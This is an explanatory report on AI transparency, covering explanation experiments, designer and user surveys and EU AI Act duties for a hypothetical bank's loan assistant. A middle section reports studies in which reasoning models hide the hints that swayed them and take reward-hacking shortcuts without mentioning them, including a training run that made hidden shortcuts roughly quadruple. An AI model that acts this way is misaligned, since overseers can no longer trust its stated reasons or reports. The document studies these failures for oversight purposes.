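| Thought the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The diagram improved accuracy by about 0.9 standard deviations in both experiments, which is a large effect. Wortham and colleagues give the scores out of 6, but the second experiment counted an extra question, which would make its maximum 8. Either way, the average person with the diagram still misunderstood a good deal about the robot. Some people, including some with science or engineering degrees, thought it was mapping the room, looking for colours or aiming at a spot in a picture. The diagram lit up whenever the robot slept, but only one of the 23 people who saw it on video worked out that the robot stopped because it was sleeping.

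The video experiment also suggests that asking people whether they understand is an unreliable way to measure understanding. Of those who saw no diagram, 68% said they understood what the robot was trying to do, yet the group scored less than a third of the available points. The diagram nearly doubled the score but hardly changed how many people claimed to understand.

Part of the improvement may have come from reading the labels, since one of the priorities on the screen was called "Detect Human". Such labels are still useful transparency. However, the questions covered behaviour that people had just watched, and didn't test whether anyone could predict what R5 would do in a different room.

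A robot can speak where a screen is impractical. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot announce its choices aloud and found that this improved people's understanding about as much as the screen did. In Wortham's work with talking robots, speech also made people who watched on video much more confident that they understood the robot. Wortham wondered whether a talking robot might deceive us more easily than a silent one.

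### Clear models and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments with 3,800 people on whether people know when to overrule a model. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that predicted apartment prices from two facts, size and number of bathrooms, and others saw one that used eight. Some could see the model's formula, including the dollar value attached to each fact, and others could not. Another group had no model. The researchers built the two models to predict the same prices for almost all the test apartments, so any difference between the groups that saw a model had to come from how the model was presented.

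For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

| Model as presented | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between own estimate and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Two facts, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight facts, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
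| Eight facts, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People who saw the short formula were much better at predicting the model's output, a gain in understanding that most supporters of interpretable models would expect. But they didn't follow the model more closely, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. The eight-part formula seems to have been worse than no formula for predicting the model's output.

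The test also included two unusual apartments that the model overpriced. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms alone contributed more than $1 million to the price. People who could see the formula could have spotted the problem, but they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't see it.

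This effect was fairly small. The published statistics imply that showing the formula explained about 1% of the variation in how far people departed from the model's price for that apartment. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, produced the same pattern, with a figure of about 3%. Even a small effect in the wrong direction is a concern for anyone who buys a transparent model to catch its mistakes.

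In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price for themselves before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. In the fourth, it disappeared only for people who got a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible formula gave people so much detail that they failed to notice the unusual apartments. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

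A bank could have loan officers record their own view before they see the model's recommendation, and its software could flag applications unlike those the model learned from. Neither remedy would earn the product credit under IEEE 7001's user levels, although in the experiments both helped people catch mistakes more than the formula did.

The researchers recruited members of the public online, and an experienced loan officer might be harder to distract. But the research on professional job counsellors in Portugal points the same way, as does the UK financial regulator's experiment on credit decisions.

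### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The apartment formula accurately showed participants how the model reached its price, because the model was a short sum, and R5's diagram came straight from the software that chose its actions. Nobody can display a large language model's calculation in a form that a loan officer could follow, so the officer usually gets text that the model has generated about itself, which may not be accurate.

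Such text can be fluent enough to satisfy the "why" and "what if" levels that IEEE 7001 sets for users. However, the model produces it the way it produces any other text, and a plausible reason need not be the one that determined the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the actual reasons, which Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet lists as veracity.

Most recent tests concern reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave a model a question, then the same question with a hint about the answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

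A similar failure could occur at the bank if an applicant's file contained a note that a manager disliked the application. The model might change its recommendation to a refusal because of the note, then write two paragraphs about the applicant's debts. Those paragraphs may be accurate, but an applicant who contested the refusal by disputing the debts would not be addressing the reason for it.

In another test, Anthropic trained models on tasks where they could earn a reward by following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most versions of the test they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Both models are old by now, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method also reveals only the influences that researchers think to plant. Its great advantage is that researchers know the real cause of the answer, which they almost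 never do in ordinary use.

Google has since published evidence that training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well on a task without doing what the task intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

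Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, states that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

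Together, these figures show how misleading the reasoning became. If the signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions are a fair guide to the total, then for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start, it took 126 at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have concluded that its behavior had improved modestly, when it had worsened and the number of hidden shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

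In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a commercial product. But a supplier could unintentionally create a similar pressure by training an assistant on customers' ratings of its explanations, which might teach it to give reasons that customers like.

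Models also differ in how much they can control what their reasoning shows. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better on CoTControl, a test of this ability, than any current model. The test didn't exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so the model's first customers couldn't have known this result.

Written reasoning can still be useful. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, and an investigator who finds such a mention has a valuable lead, though they learn much less from finding none. In its work on AI agents that sabotage research tasks, Anthropic treats the written reasoning cautiously and also checks how the agent's behaviour changes in similar runs.

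These tests examined reasoning that models wrote before answering. An explanation that a user requests afterwards could be more or less faithful, so a bank that relies on such explanations has to test them in its own product.

### Testing the reasons

An assessor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. Suppose the bank's assistant refuses an application and gives low income as the reason. The assessor submits three versions of the application 20 times each, because a language model may not give the same answer every time. The results here are invented.

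| Version | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original application | 19 |
| Higher income, nothing else changed | 18 |
| Different postcode, nothing else changed | 4 |

Changing the income made almost no difference, while changing the postcode made a large one, so the explanation was wrong. If neither change had made a difference, the assessor would need to try larger changes, or change both together, before drawing a conclusion. The method resembles Winikoff and colleagues' comparison of pairs of cases, except that the assessor creates the second case and so controls what differs.

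Answers to "what if" questions are even easier to check. If the assistant says that it would have approved a smaller loan, the assessor can submit the smaller loan and see whether it does. The assessor then reports the share of answers that match what the system does. About half the test cases should be ones where the decision changes. If the system still refuses nine in ten of the altered applications, an assistant that always answers "I would still refuse" will be right 90% of the time.

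### Testing the people

An explanation can give the system's true reasons and still not help people, as with the visible formula. To test whether its explanations help, the bank could give two groups of loan officers the same 100 past applications and show the explanations to only one group. The applications would include 20 where the bank knows the system's recommendation was wrong. These numbers are also invented.

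| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 82 |

The explanations led officers to accept eight more good recommendations but also twice as many of the system's mistakes, so overall accuracy stayed the same. A bank that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error harms the bank and its applicants. A survey would probably have found that officers liked the explanations and trusted the system more.

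Using separate groups of officers, one with explanations and one without, is safer than having each officer do half the cases each way. The second design needs fewer staff, but officers could carry what they learned from the explanations into the cases without them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar effect in a small trial, where people who had seen the short formula began to estimate prices as the model would, even before they saw its prediction for the next apartment.

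Smaller effects take more people to detect. With a single score per person, about 20 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one R5's diagram had. For an effect as small as the visible formula's in the first apartment experiment, each group would need more than 400 people. Few banks could spare that many loan officers, but a provider that sells the same product to dozens of banks could recruit officers across its customers and share the results with all of those banks.

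## Surveys and interviews with designers, users and policymakers

Someone has to decide which explanations to build before a bank can test them on its loan officers. Schor and colleagues showed IEEE 7001's user levels to designers, who would have to build what the levels require. Smith and colleagues asked users, developers and policymakers what they want from generative AI and what they think they get. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues had hospital staff and patients set the minimum transparency they would accept for five uses of AI.

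All three studies record opinions, but designers' opinions affect what the product will contain, while users' opinions affect whether anyone will look at it.

### Designers and the user levels

Between September and December 2021, Schor and colleagues ran an online survey and follow-up interviews. They received 50 responses and discarded ten from people who had answered only the questions about themselves. Of the other 40, 22 agreed to an interview. Most of the interviewees were engineers, data scientists or product designers, and more than half worked for start-ups and small businesses. In the survey, 33 people said their systems directly affected users in high-stakes matters such as jobs, health or credit.

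Each interviewee read one of the standard's scenarios, on credit scoring or content moderation, and the wording of one level (1, 2 or 3). They judged whether that level suited the scenario. Four found it appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate.

The levels worked less well for credit scoring than for content moderation. Everyone who had the credit scenario found their level incomplete, unrealistic or ill-suited to it. A product manager in finance, who had level 1, pointed out that general information about scoring leaves out what applicants could do to improve their score. Without that, he said, the information is "just a justification from the provider". A software engineer imagined a malicious colleague who followed the specification exactly but chose the most offensive of several true reasons for refusing a loan.

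Two others objected to the timing of level 3, which explains what a system has just done. One said that by the time a video maker learns why a platform penalised a video, they have already spent time making it. Under the standard's moderation scenario, creators should be able to ask in advance whether something is likely to cause a problem. That sounds like level 4, but the standard recommends levels only up to 3 for this scenario.

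The interviewees probably judged the standard more harshly than it deserves. It recommends levels 1, 2 and 3 together for both scenarios, but each interviewee saw only one level. Someone who sees only level 1 will naturally complain that the reasons for a refusal are missing, although level 3 would supply them. The product manager's complaint is more serious because none of the three levels covers what an applicant should do next.

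The interviews can't show which level designers prefer, because two of the combinations of scenario, level and order of presentation had only one interviewee each. But they offer some outside evidence on whether the levels are testable. The software engineer said he could not give a yes or no answer on whether a system met level 1, because the wording did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know.

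### Whether each level is harder than the last

Winfield and colleagues wanted the levels from 2 upwards to be "successively more demanding". In the survey, designers rated how hard each user level would be to provide. The table leaves out anyone who answered "not applicable".

| User level | Difficult | Neither | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: accessible information | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| 2: interactive training material | 16 | 6 | 7 |
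| 3: explanation of the latest activity | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| 4: explanation of activity in a given situation | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| 5: continuous, adaptive explanation | 26 | 5 | 0 |

Levels 1 and 5 rank in difficulty where the drafters would expect, but level 2 does not. About 55% of the designers called level 2 difficult, compared with 38% for level 3 and 39% for level 4. The median answer was "somewhat difficult" for level 2 and "neither easy nor difficult" for levels 3 and 4.

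The ranking depends partly on how one counts the answers, since two designers called level 2 "extremely difficult" and four said the same of level 3 and of level 4. With about 30 answers per level, a difference of five people could also be due to chance. The ratings cast doubt on the idea that difficulty rises steadily, but there are too few of them to establish a different order.

The designers' ratings also conflict with the drafters' view that, for robots, level 2 was feasible while levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art. One likely reason is that most of the surveyed designers made software. For level 2, a software team has to write training material and revise it whenever the product changes, but it may picture level 3 as a one-line message on the screen. Designers who pictured it that way may not have considered the hard part, which is making sure the message is true. The survey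 recorded how difficult designers expected the work to be, and most had probably never built a "what if" function. The survey also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, and designers might now rate levels 3 and 4 as even easier.

Deployers therefore can't assume that a higher level takes more work to provide. A bank that asks for level 2 as a modest improvement on level 1 may be asking for more work than a "why" function would take. Of the 40 designers, 14 said they were likely to provide level 4 in future, and only ten chose each of levels 2, 3 and 5.

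### Obstacles and the use of standards

Few of the designers were hostile to transparency. Of the 36 who answered, 30 agreed that designing it for users was important, and 23 thought it was difficult. They named these obstacles to providing the levels:

| Obstacle | Designers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 24 |
| Other priorities | 18 |
| Lack of design tools and methods | 13 |
| Unclear terms, such as "transparency" | 12 |
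| Lack of awareness in their teams | 9 |
| Lack of money | 9 |
| Lack of awareness among managers | 8 |

Better wording in the standard would help with the unclear terms, but not with the two most common obstacles. A customer has more influence over those. If the bank requires reasons for refusals in the contract, the supplier's designers can justify that work to a manager who wants them to do something else. Some interviewees said they lacked a measure of transparency's value that would convince their superiors, and three participants doubted that transparency was part of their job.

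Eighteen of the 22 interviewees used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see. Ten either seemed not to know what an official standard was or gave the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example. None named a standard on transparency, which is unsurprising because IEEE 7001 did not come out until the following March.

Schor and colleagues stress that lawyers, buyers and auditors also use such standards to write specifications, and that the standards are not design manuals. A design team can meet a standard that none of its members has read if someone has turned it into requirements for them. The designers' own habits suggest that this step is necessary. Asked for advice on designing for transparency, 14 recommended talking to more experienced colleagues and seven recommended standards. Several wanted to see examples of good practice.

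The sample is limited because the main author's professional and online networks influenced who took part, and 34 of the 40 participants worked in the UK or elsewhere in Europe. Only 18% of the interviewees were native English speakers, and the researchers translated the scenarios and levels aloud for five people. Some complaints about vague wording may therefore have come from difficulty with English, although an international standard has to be clear to non-native speakers too.

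### What users, builders and policymakers think they get

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (developers and members of product teams) and 56 policymakers or policy experts. They recruited 290 of the 400 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through professional contacts. About two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States or South Africa.

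Among end-users, 28% said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Smith and colleagues attribute this gap to builders' greater influence over which transparency tools exist and what form they take.

That explanation fits the results, but so does a simpler one, that builders know where to look. 80% of builders said that information about privacy was available in the tool they used, compared with 66% of end-users. Smith and colleagues suggest that technically literate people are better at finding and interpreting such information. Only 32% of end-users knew of model cards, compared with 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers. The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the remedy for a deployer is similar in either case, which is to provide documents that customers can find and understand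 without being specialists.

Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021), in *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, cited earlier research that found the same imbalance, with organisations deploying such tools almost exclusively for people who build, validate or deploy models. They planned a study to measure both how well different groups performed tasks with explanations and how much those groups trusted the system, whereas Smith and colleagues' survey covers only opinions.

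### How the gap score works

Smith and colleagues also asked about 13 features, including source citations, confidence indicators and independent audits. Respondents rated each feature's importance from 1 to 5 and said whether a generative AI tool they used had it. To compare the two answers, the researchers converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said "yes":

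gap = importance (0–100) − availability (% yes)

This calculation subtracts a share of people from a measure of how strongly people feel, so the same gap can describe very different situations. In this invented example, a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 5 becomes 100.

| | Average rating | Importance | Said "yes" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Feature B | 3 | 50 | 10% | 40 |

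Everyone considers feature A extremely important, and most people have it. Feature B is moderately important, and hardly anyone has it. A gap of 40 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of people have an unmet need, or a gap of zero that everyone is satisfied. Smith and colleagues accept that combining the two measures makes the size of a gap uncertain.

Average importance was similar across the groups, at 82 for end-users, 84 for builders and 83 for policymakers. Average availability was 47% for end-users, 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers. The average gaps between importance and availability were 35 points for end-users, 17 for builders and 22 for policymakers, though a note to one of the paper's charts gives slightly higher figures. Nearly all the difference between the groups' gaps comes from availability, so a reader could compare the availability percentages directly.

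The treatment of "I don't know" answers matters more. Smith and colleagues left them out of the availability percentages, although 121 of the 400 respondents couldn't say whether independent audits were available. If 60 end-users say yes, 90 say no and 100 don't know, leaving out the last group gives an availability of 40%, while counting them as "no" gives 24%. The second figure may better reflect the experience of people who need the information, because an audit report can't help someone who doesn't know it exists.

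The gap score has some validity, since people with larger gaps were less likely to say that current practice met their needs (a correlation of −0.50). Comparing groups on the same feature is also reasonable. For confidence indicators, the gap was 55 points for end-users, 29 for builders and 30 for policymakers. But respondents were describing whichever tool they had used, so builders and end-users may have had different products in mind.

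### How requests change with the task

Everyone in the survey read a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole and chose the three features they would find most useful. The most common choice was an explanation (74%), followed by sources (64%) and confidence (48%). Each group then got a second scenario suited to its role.

| Group | Second task | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| End-users | Ask a chatbot about a headache that has lasted four hours | 44% chose a statement of the system's limits, up from 12% |
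| Builders | Choose a model for a customer chatbot | 77% chose at least one governance feature, such as an audit or details of the training data, up from 56% |
| Policymakers | Ask a chatbot about current AI transparency standards | No shift towards governance features |

Smith and colleagues suggest that the policymakers changed little because they were still judging a chatbot's answer rather than making a regulatory decision. If so, a person's task can matter more than their profession.

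Part of the change may come from differences in the options offered. In the first scenario, the statement of limits was that the system was only for "educational study support", which is of little use to someone asking about the north pole. In the headache scenario, it was advice to see a medical professional. The builders' second list also left out two features that were on the first: a label marking the text as AI-written and access to the instructions behind the answer. Builders who would have chosen those had to choose something else, and most of the other options were governance features.

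The results still give a deployer reason to specify transparency by task as well as by stakeholder group. A loan officer checking one recommendation needs the reasons for it and some idea of how reliable it is. The same officer helping to choose between two products needs test results and audits, though IEEE 7001 would class the officer as a user in both cases.

### A hospital panel sets minimum levels

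Bjelogrlic and colleagues held six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals. Their 31 participants included 11 health professionals, four software developers, three medical students and six people representing patients, carers and parents. Between 20 and 29 attended each session. At the start, 13 of 29 participants had never come across the idea of AI transparency.

1. Participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI and what they wanted to know about it, without a definition of transparency to guide them.
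2. They sorted 26 possible indicators into "essential", "useful but not essential" and "accessory". The organisers had drawn these from the EU's AI Act, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and a Swiss standard for online government services. They kept 18.
3. For five uses of AI, participants rated the risk and, for each indicator, the minimum transparency they would need to accept that use, on a scale from 1 to 10.
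4. They heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on methods of explaining AI and the limits of those methods, then rated the same uses again.
5. Lawyers answered questions that had come up in the earlier workshops.
6. Participants voted on concrete ways to meet the indicators. The organisers also brought back two topics that had kept recurring, data confidentiality and patients' information and consent, which made 20 indicators in all.

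Participants most often called human review of an automated decision essential (84%). Explaining the factors behind a result, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence followed at 68% each. The table gives the average minimums after the briefing for all 18 indicators together and for three of them separately.

| Use of AI | All 18 | Human review | Factors behind the result | Model's confidence |
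|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that informs the public | 6.5 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Tool that summarises documents for clinicians | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Triage, which decides who is seen first | 7.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Proposing a diagnosis | 7.7 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Recommending treatment | 7.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 9.0 |

Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that people require more transparency as AI intervenes more deeply in care. The overall average does rise, but more than half of the increase comes between the public chatbot and the clinicians' tool, and the last step adds only 0.03 points. Sixteen of the 18 indicators fall at least once from one use to the next. The minimum for human review is highest for triage, which participants also considered the riskiest use.

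Participants disagreed widely. The standard deviation for a single indicator was typically between two and four points, while the overall averages differed by only 1.2 points from lowest to highest. Because the same panel rated every use, the comparison between uses is somewhat more reliable than one would expect from this spread. The exact figures would probably be different with a different panel of 27 people.

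The briefing on what explanation methods can and can't do changed the average for each use by at most 0.25 points. It did not lead participants to ask for noticeably more or less, though a longer course might have.

### From a minimum to a level

The Geneva ratings can't be converted into IEEE 7001 levels because the rating scale doesn't define what separates an 8 from a 6. The average minimum of 8.7 for explaining the factors behind a treatment recommendation shows that people care about such explanations, but not what the explanations should contain. An average is also a poor way to set a minimum, because if some people would accept a use at 6 and others only at 10, a system at 8 would still fall short for the second group.

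The votes in the last workshop are more useful because they concerned specific features. Of 151 proposals, participants accepted 79 as they stood, marked 44 for discussion and 26 for rework, and rejected two. One rejected proposal was to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. An accident investigator might well want that record, but the panel included no investigators, so its votes don't show what they need.

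The study gives deployers a procedure for choosing transparency measures. A bank could supplement the ethical risk assessment that IEEE 7001's drafters recommend with a panel of past applicants, loan officers, complaint handlers and an auditor. For each use of AI, from answering questions about loans to refusing applications automatically, the panel would vote on sample letters, screens and logs. The bank would have a record of the reasons and disagreements, and could defend its choice. It would still have to test whether applicants understood the panel's preferred letter.

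### When transparency has a price

Neither Smith and colleagues nor the Geneva team made participants give anything up in return for transparency. Every group in the survey rated every feature at about 4 or more out of 5 on average. In Geneva, participants sorted their indicators under the rule that "the impossible does not exist", meaning they should ignore feasibility.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) studied how members of the public weigh explainability against accuracy. It used two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing the issue. For each of four kinds of decision, the 36 jurors chose between three imaginary systems.

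| Decision | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors overwhelmingly chose to give up the explanation for stroke and kidney patients. One group compared receiving a kidney to a lottery win, in which "you just need to know that you won". Most wanted at least a partial explanation for job applicants and people in the criminal justice system, partly because people could learn from it and improve their prospects. A refused loan seems closer to those cases than to a stroke, although the juries did not consider credit.

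The Geneva panel set a minimum of 8.9 out of 10 for explaining a diagnosis, while 86% of the jurors chose a system that would not explain a diagnosis at all. The two groups were in different countries, several years apart, and they answered different questions. The organisers had designed the systems so that the jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanation. A hospital may be able to buy a product that offers both.

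The juries also show how much small panels can vary. Both heard the same evidence, but on selecting job applicants, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle system, while those in Manchester split evenly between all three.

In other surveys, people have given explanation more weight than accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes research in which dermatology patients gave explainability a relative weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of 596 people in Singapore, explainability had a weight of 27.7%, second only to who was responsible for the decision. Both used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options that combine several features and researchers work out how much each feature influenced their choices. The weights depend on the options, so accuracy will appear to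 matter little if all the systems on offer are almost equally accurate. The jurors' options ranged from worse than an expert to better than one.

A deployer should therefore ask people about the actual choice it faces, giving them real accuracy figures and a sample explanation. Their answers can reveal objections and missing information that the designers overlooked, but can't show how people will behave. Bjelogrlic and colleagues acknowledge that their minimums are stated preferences and that they didn't measure how far anyone would rely on the system.

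### Where the groups agree

Smith and colleagues asked end-users, builders and policymakers what mattered most in using AI, and all three groups put accuracy and privacy first. All three also favoured explanations, sources and confidence for the question about the north pole. In Geneva, one of the first things participants asked was where the AI's information came from, and the model's confidence had the highest average minimum of any indicator.

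None of IEEE 7001's user levels mentions sources or confidence, so a deployer that wants them has to add them to its specification. The deployer should also require the supplier to show that the confidence figures match how often the system is right.

Few respondents gave priority to information about wider impacts. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 5% put reports on social and environmental impact among their top three for the north pole question, and 4% of the Geneva panel called information on environmental impact essential. Regulators and researchers may still need such information even if patients don't. Policymakers in Smith and colleagues' survey rated these reports as more important than the other groups did.

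The Geneva panel's first priority, human review, is a way to get a decision changed rather than a kind of information. In Smith and colleagues' survey, only 8% of end-users chose a way to report or challenge the headache answer among their three most useful features. Participants in Geneva could call as many indicators essential as they liked, which explains some of the difference. The situations also differ, since a person can ignore a chatbot's advice about a headache but not their place in a hospital queue. A refused applicant is in a similar position to the patient, so the bank should expect applicants to ask for the reasons behind a decision and for someone with the power to reconsider it.

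## What deployment rules and guidance ask for

Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, an applicant whose loan application was assessed using automated processing can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the decision, put their own case and have a person review the decision. EU countries had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

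The AI Act, an EU law passed in 2024, adds duties for companies that develop or use AI. It lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, although most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Other rules and guidance cover the developers of large models, explanations to individuals and reports to investors.

### Instructions for the deployer

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use. These resemble the accessible information at level 1 of IEEE 7001's scale for users, but the Act lists their contents. The bank's supplier would have to state:

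- what the system is for, and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm
- how accurate it was in testing, and what accuracy the bank can expect
- how well it performs for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- how to interpret its output, and what it can provide to explain that output, where applicable
- what human oversight it needs
- how to collect, store and interpret its logs

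The instructions must also be "correct", which corresponds to "truthful" in IEEE's definition of transparency. Providers will have to upload them to a public EU database, so a consumer group could read instructions that a provider wrote for banks.

The Act requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but it sets no figure or grade for transparency. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, with no outside certifier. The authorities can ask for the technical file later, and a bank's authority is normally its financial supervisor.

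### Explanations for the person affected

The bank has its own duties towards applicants. Article 26 requires it to tell them that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make the decision. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person has to ask for the explanation, and the article sets no deadline for providing it.

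IEEE 7001's user levels don't mention the system's role in a decision. For example, a loan officer may have followed the system's score without question or used it only to settle a close case, and an applicant deciding whether to appeal would want to know which.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little for ordinary consumer loans. It matters more for mortgages, especially when an officer makes the final decision. The GDPR's right to an explanation covers automated decisions. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, which was based on that right, the Court of Justice suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

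Article 86 looks more weakly enforced than the other duties. The Act's main list of breaches, which carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, includes Articles 26 and 50 but not Article 86. Each country therefore has to decide what happens to a bank that refuses to explain a decision.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and a system need not be high-risk to fall under it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts four duties, two for providers and two for deployers:

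- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

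People must get this information no later than their first interaction or exposure. The article covers systems rather than models, as Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains, so it applies to a bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model. An inspector can check the first duty by opening the chatbot.

The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, only 13 days before the duties began. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. They are not binding, but Stephenson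 Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

### Dates and standards

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, for most systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
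| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment did not mention Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027, so applicants probably can't use it before then.

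Many credit-scoring products may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. A system counts as already on the market once the provider has sold the first unit of that type and model, so a supplier that sells one copy in November 2027 could sell the same design to other banks in 2029 without Article 13 instructions. It is unclear whether retraining a credit model on new data would count as a significant change. A bank that wants the instructions would be safer requiring them in its contract than relying on the law.

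Parliament and the Council gave the lack of standards as one reason for the delay. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. This "presumption of conformity" applies only once the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal, as Autischer and colleagues explain. The European standards bodies' programme includes a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which would be the nearest official counterpart to IEEE 7001. The transparency vocabulary ISO/IEC 12792 is already a European standard, but that alone does not give companies the presumption.

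Following a code of practice does not create a presumption that a company complies, as the European Parliament and Council state in the amendment. One such code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, appeared in June 2026. A company that signs it shows good faith and follows a method the Commission helped develop, but may still have to prove that it complies.

### Documents about models

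The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a Model Documentation Form. Developers that sign the code use it to record a model's architecture, size, licence, permitted uses, training data, computing power and energy use. The form specifies who is entitled to each item. Firms that build the model into their own systems get their items without having to ask, and the developer should normally answer their further questions within 14 days. Authorities get theirs on request. The public has no right to the form, but it does get a separate summary of the training data.

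A bank can get the information directly if it builds its own loan assistant on the model. If it instead buys a finished scoring product built on the same model, it is not entitled to the form, and its supplier receives the information but the bank does not.

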